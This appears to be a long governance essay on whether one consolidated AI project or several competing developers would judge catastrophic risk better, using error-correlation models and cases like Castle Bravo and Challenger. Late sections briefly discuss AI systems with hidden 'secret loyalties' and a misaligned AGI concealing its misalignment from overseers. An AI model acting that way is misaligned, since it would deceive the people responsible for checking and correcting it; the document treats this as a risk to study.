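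The low forecasts may partly reflect the question's rules, which count a solution only once the institute that offers the prize accepts it, at least two years after publication. But Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who knew about the two-year wait, still gave a 40% chance. Mayland's main reason was a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland noted that other forecasters might not have seen the statement. An estimate based on evidence that others lack can be more useful to a group than many estimates based on the same information.

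Groups forecasting AI progress have erred in different directions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress, while the leaders of AI companies had mostly expected slightly too much. Epoch AI analysed a separate survey of forecasts for 2025 and found that the medians were about right on several tests of AI ability. The clear exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, on which the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

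These errors concern how fast AI improves, but a risk estimate also depends on how much harm and good a system would do. If everyone underestimates a system's abilities, they may underestimate both its benefits and its dangers. Still, Todd's comparison suggests that the errors developers share can differ from those outsiders share, which adds to the case for including outsiders in the pool.

### What developers have in common

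AI developers could make the same mistakes because they read the same research and use some of the same tests. If the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack was harder than attacking a real company, it made both Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 look safer than they were. Researchers also move between companies and take their methods with them. Geoffrey Irving, for example, has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

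Commercial pressure can bias developers' risk judgments. It can also make their errors correlated if it rises and falls for all the companies at once, perhaps after a rival's launch or before a round of fundraising.

Other factors make developers' risk judgments differ. Their safety frameworks require new tests at different points, as the comparison of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind showed, and each company knows details of its own models that the others don't. Their leaders also give very different estimates of the chance of disaster, although people can disagree widely about AI in general and still miss the same flaw in a particular system.

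A common test can therefore raise or lower the chance of a wrong go-ahead, depending on who decides. Under the any-one rule, five developers that switched from independent tests to a common one would all make the same decision, and the chance of a wrong go-ahead would fall from 57.8% to 15.9%. If they pooled their estimates, the same switch would raise that chance from 1.3% to 15.9%. With pooling, one common test does better than five independent ones only if its typical error is less than about 45% of each independent test's.

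If five developers ran their own tests and then shared all their results, they would also end up with identical estimates, but those estimates would draw on five sets of evidence and be wrong only 1.3% of the time. Close agreement among developers is therefore much more reassuring when it comes after they have compared independent results than when they started from the same results.

None of these studies measured ρ for AI developers' judgments of risk. To measure it, someone would need estimates that several developers had recorded in advance for each of many releases, and would have to learn later what each release was really worth. Developers publish no such estimates.

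Uncertainty about how closely developers' errors are correlated makes a large difference to how well pooling works. If the correlation were about 0.2, as it was for Spiro's human forecasters, five developers would count as 2.8 independent judges, and their average would wrongly approve the harmful system 4.8% of the time. If it were about 0.6, as it was for Li and Hai's models, they would count as 1.5 judges and wrongly approve the system 11.3% of the time. Developers that rely more on AI to assess their systems might move from the lower correlation towards the higher one.

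Adding one judge with different errors can help more than adding any number of similar ones. Suppose the five developers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, and an outside evaluator is as accurate as each of them but errs independently. The most accurate weighted average gives the outsider three times the weight of any one developer, and the effective number of independent judges rises from 1.67 to 2.67. The chance of a wrong go-ahead falls from 9.8% to 5.1%. Adding an unlimited number of developers like the first five would lower it only to 7.9%. The evaluator would need its own tests and direct access to the system, because one that only read the developers' test reports would repeat many of their errors.

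## When one project decides alone

A consolidated project works much like a rule that the tallest person in a group decides for everyone. Such a rule removes the unilateralist's curse but leaves that person's mistakes uncorrected. In the five-person example from Bostrom and colleagues, it does nearly as well as having everyone work out the right threshold for acting, though they doubt that any real group would accept the rule.

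When the true value is −1, the rule lowers the chance of a wrong go-ahead from 57.8% to 15.9%. This is about three-quarters of the reduction that averaging the five estimates would achieve, but the remaining 15.9% is still about twelve times the 1.3% chance under averaging.

Choosing the tallest developer amounts to choosing at random, because height is unrelated to optimism. A government that wanted to win a race would probably instead build its project around the company that had moved fastest, which might also be one of the most optimistic. This choice of developer can matter more than the decision to consolidate. Suppose again that half of the variance in a developer's error comes from its lasting outlook and half from its tests of the particular system. A project built around the developer with the most optimistic outlook of the five would wrongly go ahead 41.4% of the time. One built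 around the most cautious would do so only 1.5% of the time, but it would refuse 41.4% of systems worth +1.

### Two rival blocs

If two rival blocs each consolidate, the any-one rule applies again, with two deciders. The chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is 29.2% if their errors are independent and 25.5% if the error correlation is 0.5. Bostrom and colleagues write that where no international law applies, deferring to national laws only moves the problem up to the level of nations, and the nation with the most favorable view of an initiative is the most likely to allow it.

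If each project really combined five independent views, the chance that at least one would wrongly go ahead would fall to 2.5%. But if fear of falling behind raised both projects' estimates by 0.5, that chance would be 52.2%, nearly as high as it was for the five developers before consolidation.

The AI Futures Project's plan would deliberately keep more than one decision-maker. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, each country would regulate its own companies and could verify what the others were doing, with no single global regulator. A more permissive regulator could still approve a bad system unless the agreement itself forbade it. However, the plan would also make AI research public, so the regulators would be judging from much the same evidence.

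A single global project would leave no other developer to make its own judgment of the risks. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests that such a project could strike a better balance between development and safety research, and that the countries involved could continue to restrict it. The paper also warns that creating the project might require unprecedented cooperation between states, and that the project could become powerful relative to any single member.

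### A project's bias and spread

A project with thousands of staff doesn't judge like one person making one guess. Two numbers describe its estimates better. Its bias, b, is how far they are too high on average, and its spread, s, is the standard deviation of the random error that remains. When the true value is −1, the project wrongly goes ahead if its random error is greater than 1 − b. The chance of that is

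1 − Φ((1 − b) / s)

Φ (phi) is the usual symbol for the function F from the five-developer example, where the errors followed a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Dividing by s converts the distance the error has to cover into standard deviations. With b = 0 and s = 1, the formula gives the same 15.9% as before.

The table shows the chance of a wrong go-ahead for three kinds of project. The middle one has five internal views whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

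| Bias (b) | Five independent views (s = 0.447) | Five partly shared views (s = 0.775) | One shared view (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.04% | 2.6% | 6.7% |
| 0 | 1.3% | 9.8% | 15.9% |
| +0.5 | 13.2% | 25.9% | 30.9% |
| +1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| +1.2 | 67.3% | 60.2% | 57.9% |

An unbiased project that combined five independent views would match the accuracy of the developers' pooled estimate. It might do better than rival companies could in practice, since colleagues have less reason than competitors to hide test results or exaggerate. This is probably the best argument that consolidation improves judgment. But a project whose staff all share one view would judge risk no better than a single developer, however many people it employs.

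How the project comes about could affect where it falls in this range. In October 2026 Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff about three possible ways to govern superintelligence, according to a report in The Information relayed by the Chinese technology site Huxiu in *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026). They were an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, a merger of the main laboratories, and a single company so far ahead that it could stop everyone else. Altman preferred the inspectorate and opposed the dominant company. Unlike a dominant company, a merged project would at least begin with several teams that had formed separate views.

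The merged teams might not stay independent for long, because they would share tests, managers and probably a single model. The economist Raaj Sah points out in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (1991) that people never pass on facts and nuances of judgment perfectly, and that communication can also spread one person's mistakes to others. So a project could start with a spread near 0.447 and drift towards 1 as its staff came to think alike.

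A consolidated project's bias would have to be very large before it did worse than the any-one rule. With s = 1, the project errs as often as five unbiased free developers when its bias reaches about 1.2, which is more than the actual harm of the system it is judging. If the project contains five independent views, the break-even bias is slightly lower, about 1.1, because a more precise estimate with a large bias is wrong more often.

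Those figures assume that the free developers are unbiased and independent. If commercial pressure raised each of their estimates by 0.5, a project with s = 1 would need a bias of 2 to do as badly as they do. But if the developers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the curse would be weaker, and the project would do as badly with a bias of about 0.8.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that an American government project without enough caution and security could damage national security more than the present arrangement does. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2025) thinks that even if one international project worked under tight controls and everyone else stopped, human extinction would be by far the most likely outcome. In the formula, a project that wrongly goes ahead more than half the time must have a bias greater than the system's true harm.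 If MIRI is right, better pooling inside the project would make the outcome worse, and only a change in the project's outlook or a ban would help.

### What a pause can correct

A project with no close rivals could stop for a few months and retest its system. This would reduce the errors that come from particular tests, but the same people would interpret the new results. If half of the variance in the project's error comes from its outlook, a second independent round of tests lowers the chance of a wrong go-ahead from 15.9% to 12.4%. Unlimited rounds would lower it only to 7.9%.

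Averaging the project's first estimate with that of one equally good, independent developer with a different outlook would also lower it to 7.9%, the same reduction that unlimited further testing by the project would achieve.

A pause could still be worth more than this suggests, because the project could use the time to make the system safer instead of only measuring it. That would change the true value, which pooling judgments cannot do. But an optimistic project might not recognise that it has a reason to pause.

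### One approval or two

A project can also divide the decision among several internal reviewers. Sah and Stiglitz call the arrangement in which either of two reviewers can approve a proposal a "polyarchy", and the one in which both must agree a "hierarchy". If each independently approves a given kind of proposal with probability p, the chances of approval are

either may approve: p + (1 − p)p = p(2 − p)

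both must approve: p × p = p²

If each reviewer approves a harmful system 15.9% of the time, it goes ahead 29.2% of the time when either approval is enough and 2.5% of the time when both are required. If each approves a good system 84.1% of the time, the figures are 97.5% and 70.8%. Requiring both approvals therefore prevents most of the wrong go-aheads but also blocks nearly three in ten good systems.

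The arrangements give different results only when the reviewers disagree, so Sah and Stiglitz suggest asking whether proposals that split them do more good than harm on average. If so, one approval should be enough; otherwise, both reviewers should have to approve. In the example, reviewers split equally often over good systems and bad ones. If the two kinds are equally common but a bad system does ten times as much harm as a good one does good, the project should require both approvals, provided the extra harm doesn't make bad systems easier to spot.

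The reviewers' strictness matters too. Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, show that when good and bad proposals are equally common and equally important, the polyarchy, in which either reviewer may approve, does better if each reviewer's approval rates for good and bad proposals add up to less than 100%. For example, strict reviewers might each approve 60% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones. If either may approve, the rates become 84% and 19%. If both must approve, they fall to 36% and 1%, so most good proposals are rejected. Lenient reviewers who each approve 90% of good proposals and 40% of bad ones do better when both must approve, because that lets through 16% of the bad proposals instead of 64%.

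Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions favouring the polyarchy were more plausible. Like their point about bankruptcy, this applies better to firms whose mistakes mainly hurt themselves than to AI developers.

Requiring a second approval inside one organisation may also add less protection than it appears to. If the two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, they both approve the harmful system 6.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% if their errors are independent. Each reviewer also has reason to be less strict because the other must approve too, as in a unanimous vote.

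Sah and Stiglitz also consider mixtures, such as several separate hierarchies, any of which may go ahead. Two rival blocs would be an example if each required two independent internal approvals. At least one bloc would release the harmful system 5.0% of the time, and both would refuse a system worth +1 only 8.5% of the time. A lone developer would make each of these errors 15.9% of the time, so two projects with strong internal checks can do better than one project without any.

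Sah and Stiglitz argue that a single project can't always copy these arrangements by setting up independent teams inside itself. They therefore call it misleading to treat a single project as at least as good as several, even though separate companies can't easily turn themselves into one. Whoever runs the project has the right to intervene, and with it an obligation to do so when something seems wrong. Internal teams would judge as separately as rival companies do only if the leadership firmly committed not to interfere, and a leadership under pressure to deliver may find that commitment hard to keep.

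### Too many vetoes

The more approvals a project requires, the closer it comes to the reversed curse, in which a single veto can block a good decision. In an example that Bostrom and colleagues take from Norse mythology, the god Baldr could return from the dead only if everything in the world wept for him. Everything wept except one giantess, so he remained dead.

An international project could easily run into this problem. If the nine possible founders of the Intelsat-style project each had a veto instead of a weighted vote, and judged independently, they would refuse a system worth +1 in 78.9% of cases. Giving an internal safety office, a security service and a finance ministry a veto each would have a similar effect.

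Sah gives examples of good ideas that survived only because more than one organisation could accept them. Almost every large office equipment company failed to see a market for photocopying, and Xerox was the exception. Two economics journals rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's paper on pricing options before one of them changed its mind. The paper later became one of the most influential in finance. Sah thinks reviewers are especially likely to reject unfamiliar ideas, because they have few past cases to compare them with and find them hard to explain to one another. Over time, if a project almost always rejects unusual proposals, its researchers will stop making them.

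A sceptical manager could reject an unusual safety method, just as one could reject an unusual product. If there were only one project, that decision could end work on the method everywhere.

Requiring unanimous approval makes sense only when the expected harm from bad systems is far greater than the expected benefit from good ones. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, work out how many approvals a committee should require. For five independent reviewers who are each right 84.1% of the time, requiring three approvals is best when the ratio of expected harm to expected benefit is below about 5.3. Above that ratio they should require four, and above about 149 they should require all five. Some people would put the ratio for the most dangerous AI systems higher than 149, and by their estimate every reviewer should have a veto, if the reviewers vote honestly.

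The effect of requiring unanimity also depends on which decision needs the approvals. Suppose a harmful project is already under way and can stop only if all five of its overseers agree. Any one of them can then keep it going, so it continues 57.8% of the time. A unanimity requirement that looked cautious before the project began would now work as the any-one rule.

### The same average with wider swings

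Sah also asks how a society fares when few people hold authority instead of many. He compares people in authority to investment managers. A society with one authority gives all its wealth to one manager, while a society with many divides it equally among several. The managers act independently, are drawn at random from the same pool, and gain no advantage from handling larger sums. Under these assumptions, the average return is the same however many managers there are, but it varies more when there are few, because there are fewer others to offset a bad manager's results.

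Suppose each authority independently has a 10% chance of losing everything it controls. A single authority in control of everything would lose it all 10% of the time. Five authorities that each control a fifth would also lose 10% on average, but they would lose everything only once in 100,000 times.

These swings matter most when a society can't recover from a large loss. Sah's example is a country whose credit rating falls so far that it can't borrow to rebuild. Suppose a society can recover from losing two-fifths of what it has, but not three-fifths. In any one period, five authorities cause an irreversible loss 0.9% of the time, compared with 10% for a single authority. Over ten periods, if new authorities take over each time and the society fully recovers from smaller losses, the chance of an irreversible loss rises to 8% with five authorities and 65% with one.

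But this depends on each failure staying within its own fifth. If a single disastrous AI system could irreversibly harm the whole world, dividing authority among five developers would raise the risk from 10% to 41%, the chance that at least one of the five turns out to be disastrous. Sah's argument therefore favours several projects for harms that stay local, such as money wasted on a poor line of research, and a single project for harms that spread to everyone.

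His point about variation still applies to a single project's judgment. An unbiased project wrongly goes ahead 15.9% of the time on average, but that average is taken over the many projects a country might have ended up with. If half of the error variance comes from outlook, a project whose outlook is one standard deviation more optimistic than average makes the mistake 33.9% of the time, and one whose outlook is one standard deviation more cautious makes it 0.8% of the time. The country gets only one of these projects, and that project's outlook may affect many decisions.

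The way a project appoints its managers can make it more likely that they are all good or all bad. In Sah and Stiglitz's 1985 model, each of two managers in a polyarchy chooses their own successor, while in a hierarchy the senior manager chooses both. Suppose that good managers choose a good successor 90% of the time and bad managers do so 30% of the time. In the long run, three-quarters of managers are good in either system. But both managers are bad 13% of the time in the hierarchy, compared with about 6% in the polyarchy, because a bad senior manager chooses both successors.

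Supporters of a single project could reply that people would choose its leaders more carefully, since so much would depend on them. Sah accepts that selection on merit is better than bribery or nepotism, but doubts that it solves the problem. Candidates learn to pass whatever test the selectors use, and nobody can fully foresee which qualities will matter. Several projects with different leaders are more likely to include a leader with the right qualities. Coordination under a single authority has benefits, but Sah notes that it also causes delay, which does more harm when circumstances change quickly.

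As evidence, Sah pointed out in 1991 that most developing countries had highly centralised governments, and that a few, such as South Korea and Singapore, had done very well while most had done badly. This fits the prediction that results vary widely under centralised governments. But the same pattern would appear if centralised governments did worse on average and a few had been lucky, so it is weak evidence that centralised and decentralised governments do equally well on average.

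### What competitors can see

Rivals can also correct one another's judgment by looking for faults in each other's work. In their 2024 paper for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson list this among the benefits of competition. A company gains by exposing flaws in a competitor's system, publishing safety research that makes it look responsible, and making safer products if customers can tell the difference. A single Western project would end these "races to the top" along with the race to cut corners.

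The loss would be greatest if someone were hiding something. Hadshar and Davidson worry about secret loyalties, meaning hidden tendencies in an AI system to serve its developers or a small group. With only one project, no competing developer would look for them. The government would also be a weaker check, because it would be closely tied to the project. Officials could write checks and balances into the project's rules, but they could also remove them later, whereas a company can't choose to have no competitors.

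Hadshar and Davidson grant that a single project could pool all the West's computing power, build a longer lead over China and use that lead to pause. But they question whether each step would follow. China might consolidate in response, or try harder to steal the model, and bureaucracy might slow the Western project down. Politicians who had created the project to beat China might also find it harder to defend a pause. Their best guess is that centralising would probably be bad overall, mainly because it would concentrate power, though they call the question very unclear. They think how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are.

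In an online discussion of Forethought's paper, a critic objected that having more projects means repeating the risk more times. A co-author replied that it is also plausible that "one good apple saves the bunch". One responsible lab might find a reliable way to keep AI under control and share it, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training methods are dangerous.

Either of them could be right, depending on whether projects share a solution. Suppose each project has a 40% chance of learning how to make its systems safe. With one project, there is a 60% chance that nobody learns. With five independent projects, that chance falls to 7.8%, so five are far better than one if the successful ones share what they know. If they don't share it, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the five builds its system without knowing how to make it safe. The critic doubted that companies would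 give competitors such valuable knowledge. The author expected one project's success to matter more than another's failure over the next few years, but thought this could easily reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

Later in the discussion, the same author wrote that two projects are probably better than one or six. If both are unbiased, the second project adds wrong go-aheads unless its presence improves the first one's judgment. The improvement would not have to be very large, since a lone project with s = 1 errs as often as two unbiased ones when its bias is about 0.45. If losing its last competitor would make a project more optimistic than that, two projects that watched each other would make fewer wrong go-aheads than one that nobody could correct.

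## How large single projects have judged their own dangers

Nobody knows how biased a single AI project would be, but other large projects have had to judge whether their own work might cause a disaster. Four left a useful record: the first atomic bomb, a hydrogen bomb test, the Space Shuttle and a particle collider.

### Whether the first bomb would ignite the air

In the summer of 1942, physicists met in Berkeley to discuss nuclear weapons. Edward Teller pointed out that an atomic bomb would produce temperatures never before seen on Earth. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse together, and if that released enough energy to make neighbouring nuclei fuse too, the reaction could spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel by train to discuss it with his superior, Arthur Compton.

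Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe how the physicists judged whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Fusion would add energy to the hot air, but the air would also lose energy as X-rays, which pass straight out through it. The fire could spread only if the air gained more energy than it lost. Hans Bethe, who ran the theory division at the project's Los Alamos weapons laboratory, estimated that this was very unlikely. Even when physicists there assumed the highest fusion rates that theory allowed and a temperature more than 100 times the bomb's, the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60.

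But when the project tested its first bomb in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The test did not ignite the atmosphere. A year later, Teller and two colleagues set out the argument more fully in a secret report. They still thought further work highly desirable, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In the 1950s, experimenters at Oak Ridge National Laboratory made the measurements and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the government wanted the data.

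In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) gives the physicists credit for checking whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, since some teams would have dismissed the idea. But wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and people building a weapon for their own country had a reason to want a reassuring answer. Ord also doubts that a handful of scientists from one nation had any right to decide for everyone else that they had checked enough.

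Assuming the worst was probably their best protection. Because they used the highest possible fusion rates, the lack of measurements was unlikely to make the result too optimistic. But worst-case assumptions helped only with the reactions they had thought of. Wiescher and Langanke point out that the 1946 report left one out, in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. That reaction posed no danger of igniting the air, but by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the atmosphere's share of radioactive carbon.

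Germany had its own nuclear project. If Teller's fear that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere had been right, a German test would have been as dangerous as an American one, and the world's safety would have depended on both projects noticing the danger. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, later recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a nuclear reaction might continue out of control and getting no final answer.

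### The Castle Bravo test

On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the bomb's designers had predicted a yield of five to six megatons (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT). The actual yield was 15 megatons.

Ord explains that the bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers at Los Alamos expected the lithium-6, which made up only 40% of the lithium, to add to the explosion and assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would do nothing. The lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) notes that the government still kept the details of its scientists' miscalculation classified, so this is the usual explanation but not an official one.

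Nobody outside the secret programme could check the prediction, because the government had told the public only that it would hold tests in the Pacific that year. Fallout made people on nearby islands gravely ill, and officials evacuated 236 islanders and 28 American military personnel. It also contaminated the 23-man crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September of a liver illness that the radiation may have made worse. The boat had been 14 miles outside the official danger area, which existed to keep foreign observers away rather than to protect health. Even if secrecy did not contribute to the miscalculation, it kept the crew from being warned.

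Castle Bravo makes Ord less confident in the earlier calculation of whether a bomb would ignite the air. For a decision that could end the world, he would want less than a 1% chance of a major error, and Castle Bravo's designers made one despite having more time and knowing more about fusion. That is a fair reason to limit trust in even excellent physicists, but the two calculations used different methods. The earlier physicists exaggerated every reaction they knew about, whereas Castle Bravo's designers assumed that one possible reaction would contribute nothing.

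### The Space Shuttle before Challenger

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past a rubber O-ring seal in one of its booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident, and his appendix to its report describes how NASA had estimated the risk.

Feynman reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

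Experience with other rockets supported the engineers. The range safety official had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that great care might bring it slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that these rockets were unmanned, and wrote that the probability of success with people aboard was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

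For the main engines alone, there were four estimates of the chance of failure:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

A simple average of the four estimates, counting the consultant's as 1.5 in 100, is about 1 in 220, roughly 460 times the managers' figure. NASA had the independent views that pooling needs, but its managers used the most optimistic one, much as if they were following the any-one rule inside a single organisation.

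Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. The chance of at least one loss by then was 22% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, but 0.025% if it was 1 in 100,000, as managers had claimed. We can't work out the true rate from one accident, but it makes the managers' figure very hard to believe.

Feynman also found that NASA's standards had slipped a little at a time. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any erosion. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the depth at which the seal would fail, and officials described this as "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared it to a bridge beam that has cracked a third of the way through under its normal load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked. Officials also counted each flight that came back safely as evidence that the erosion was acceptable.

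He offered two explanations for the managers' confidence. They may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep government money coming in, or they may have believed their own figure, which would mean they were hardly communicating with their engineers. In the first case, commercial or political pressure biased the estimate. In the second, the organisation failed to pool what its own staff knew.

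One part of the same programme did much better. A separate group tested the shuttle's flight software as if it were a customer looking for faults. It had found only about six errors, and the staff treated each one as very serious. Feynman rated this system "of the highest quality", so a single project can contain a check on itself. But he also reported that managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests because they considered them expensive and, so late in the shuttle's history, unnecessary. Sah and Stiglitz's worry that leaders can always interfere with internal teams therefore applied here too.

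### The collider, and the chance that an argument is wrong

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN collides protons at very high energies. Before it started up, some people feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a clump of "strange matter" that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Others feared it might change empty space into a different state in which life could not exist.

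In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published an analysis of the black hole risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe it as three arguments, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail:

1. Several theories imply that such tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once.
2. Black holes that didn't evaporate could be dangerous in a collider but harmless when cosmic rays make them only if they quickly lost their electric charge. Black holes that can't evaporate probably can't do that either.
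3. If they were both stable and uncharged, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last anyway, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Mangano later spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The Large Hadron Collider has since run for years without a disaster, as they predicted, but that would also be the likely result if the risk had been one in a million.

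Ord and colleagues did not claim to have found a mistake in the physics. Their objection was that a calculation gives the chance of disaster only if the calculation itself is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. The overall chance is

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it does. The risk from a flawed report is then one in a million, and the total is just over that, about a thousand times the report's own figure. Even if the report's figure were 10⁻⁴⁰, the total would still be about one in a million, because almost all of the risk comes from the chance of a flaw.

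One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of how many papers have serious flaws. A statistical model of medical retractions suggested that between 1 and 10 of every 1,000 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues also cite a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, though most were rounding or copying mistakes.

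An earlier American collider had operated with a flawed safety argument. The analysis behind its safety report put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year, partly because the Earth and the stars had survived natural collisions of the same kind. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could not have observed anything else, because they exist only where their planet has survived. Correcting the error lowered the estimated risk, so the mistake was harmless, but the experts who approved the collider had missed it. Tegmark and Bostrom could find it because the argument was public.

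### Why a second argument helps

Checking the same argument again mostly catches calculation errors. Ord and colleagues also describe errors in the model, such as leaving out lithium-7, and errors in the underlying theory. For example, Lord Kelvin calculated in the nineteenth century that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew that radioactivity was heating the Earth from within, and redoing the calculation would not have revealed it.

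A separate argument can still be right when the first has failed. In the example, if more careful checking halved the chance of a flaw, the risk would fall from about one in a million to one in two million. If someone instead added a second, independent argument that was equally reliable, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million. The total risk would be about two in a billion, 500 times lower than with one argument.

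Shared errors reduce the benefit here too. If one in ten flaws in the first argument also undermined the second, the risk would be about one in ten million, which is still a tenfold improvement but far less than a 500-fold one. The three black hole arguments use partly different evidence, some from theory and some from observations of stars, and Ord and colleagues think this makes the combined case much stronger than any single argument.

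They nevertheless thought that the safety report should not settle the question. If the collider's expected harm had to stay below 1,000 deaths, and there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that the report's argument was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to assume that it was. Physicists could reply that a flaw in the argument wouldn't make the collider dangerous by itself, because several other unlikely things would also have to be true. This seems right, but somebody would still need to show how unlikely those things were.

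Ord and colleagues answer the common objection that this reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, since we can't be completely sure that doing so won't destroy the world. They reply that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. A collider is different because people have described specific ways it might do harm.

For AI, the argument matters most when a developer claims that the danger is tiny. Suppose a developer puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 10% chance that its reasoning is flawed, and if it is, the risk is 10%. The overall risk is then about 1%, which is 10,000 times the developer's figure. Under the same assumptions, a developer that had estimated the risk at 10% would not need to change its estimate.

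### What caused the errors

| Case | Who could check beforehand | What the project expected | What happened | Likely cause of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the air, 1945 | Only people inside the secret project | Almost no chance of ignition | No ignition | None in the conclusion |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Only people inside the secret programme | 5 to 6 megatons | 15 megatons | A shared technical assumption |
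| Space Shuttle, to 1986 | Engineers and a few outsiders, whose figures managers did not adopt | 1 loss in 100,000 flights | 1 loss in 25 flights | Pressure on managers, disregarded disagreement, or both |
| Large Hadron Collider | Anyone who knew the physics | No significant risk | No disaster | None known |

The two errors would have needed different remedies. If all the Castle Bravo designers assumed that lithium-7 was inert, neither averaging their predictions nor hiring more designers with the same training would have helped. The shuttle programme already had people with better estimates, so it needed a way for those estimates to influence decisions. Feynman's evidence doesn't show whether managers deliberately suppressed the engineers' views or never absorbed them.

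We can't infer from four cases how often single projects misjudge their own dangers. People remember Castle Bravo and Challenger because they went wrong, and the fear of igniting the air because it was so extraordinary. Projects that estimated their risks correctly, such as a dam that held as its builders expected, get less attention. Sah's result that outcomes vary more when few people hold authority also means we should expect some spectacular failures from single projects even if their average record is good.

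There is also no comparable count of dangers that several independent groups judged for themselves, but the early history of the atomic bomb offers one example. In March 1939, Teller, Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi met in New York to decide whether to publish work showing that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. Fermi wanted to publish, but the other two outvoted him and he accepted the decision. Szilard also asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in France to keep quiet, but they published that March and April. On 29 April, German officials held a secret meeting on nuclear fission, and a secret project in the war office followed. The New York vote bound only the people who took part in it, so the outcome still followed the any-one rule. Judging that rule by this case would be as misleading as judging single projects by Challenger.

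### Secrecy in an AGI project

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo applies the history of the atomic bomb to AI. He guesses that companies have typically had a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it. He expects the leaders of the first AGI project to keep their system secret for longer, because they will fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a government order to stop.

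Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for making the system trustworthy and judging whether they had succeeded. A similarly small group of company leaders and officials close to the president would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously and which fixes were too expensive. They would bring in few outside experts, since any expert might leak. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a system that is more capable than people and misaligned, meaning it lacks the goals it should have, while the people in charge believe it is aligned.

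The atmospheric calculation shows that a small, secret group can answer a frightening question correctly. But those physicists understood the relevant laws fairly well and could use them to put an upper limit on the danger. Kokotajlo points out that AI developers have no such laws for predicting what goals a model will have after training. He therefore expects similar arguments inside an AGI project, with fewer calculations and more speculation. A misaligned system might also hide its misalignment, so a long run without incidents would be even weaker evidence of safety than the shuttle's 24 earlier flights.

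Castle Bravo fits his account better, because a secret group made a serious error that nobody outside could correct. Openness might not have prevented the error, though, since outside physicists might have made the same assumption about lithium-7. The shuttle supports his point about leaders but not the one about secrecy. NASA's engineers had estimated the danger, but their managers still relied on a figure about a thousand times lower.

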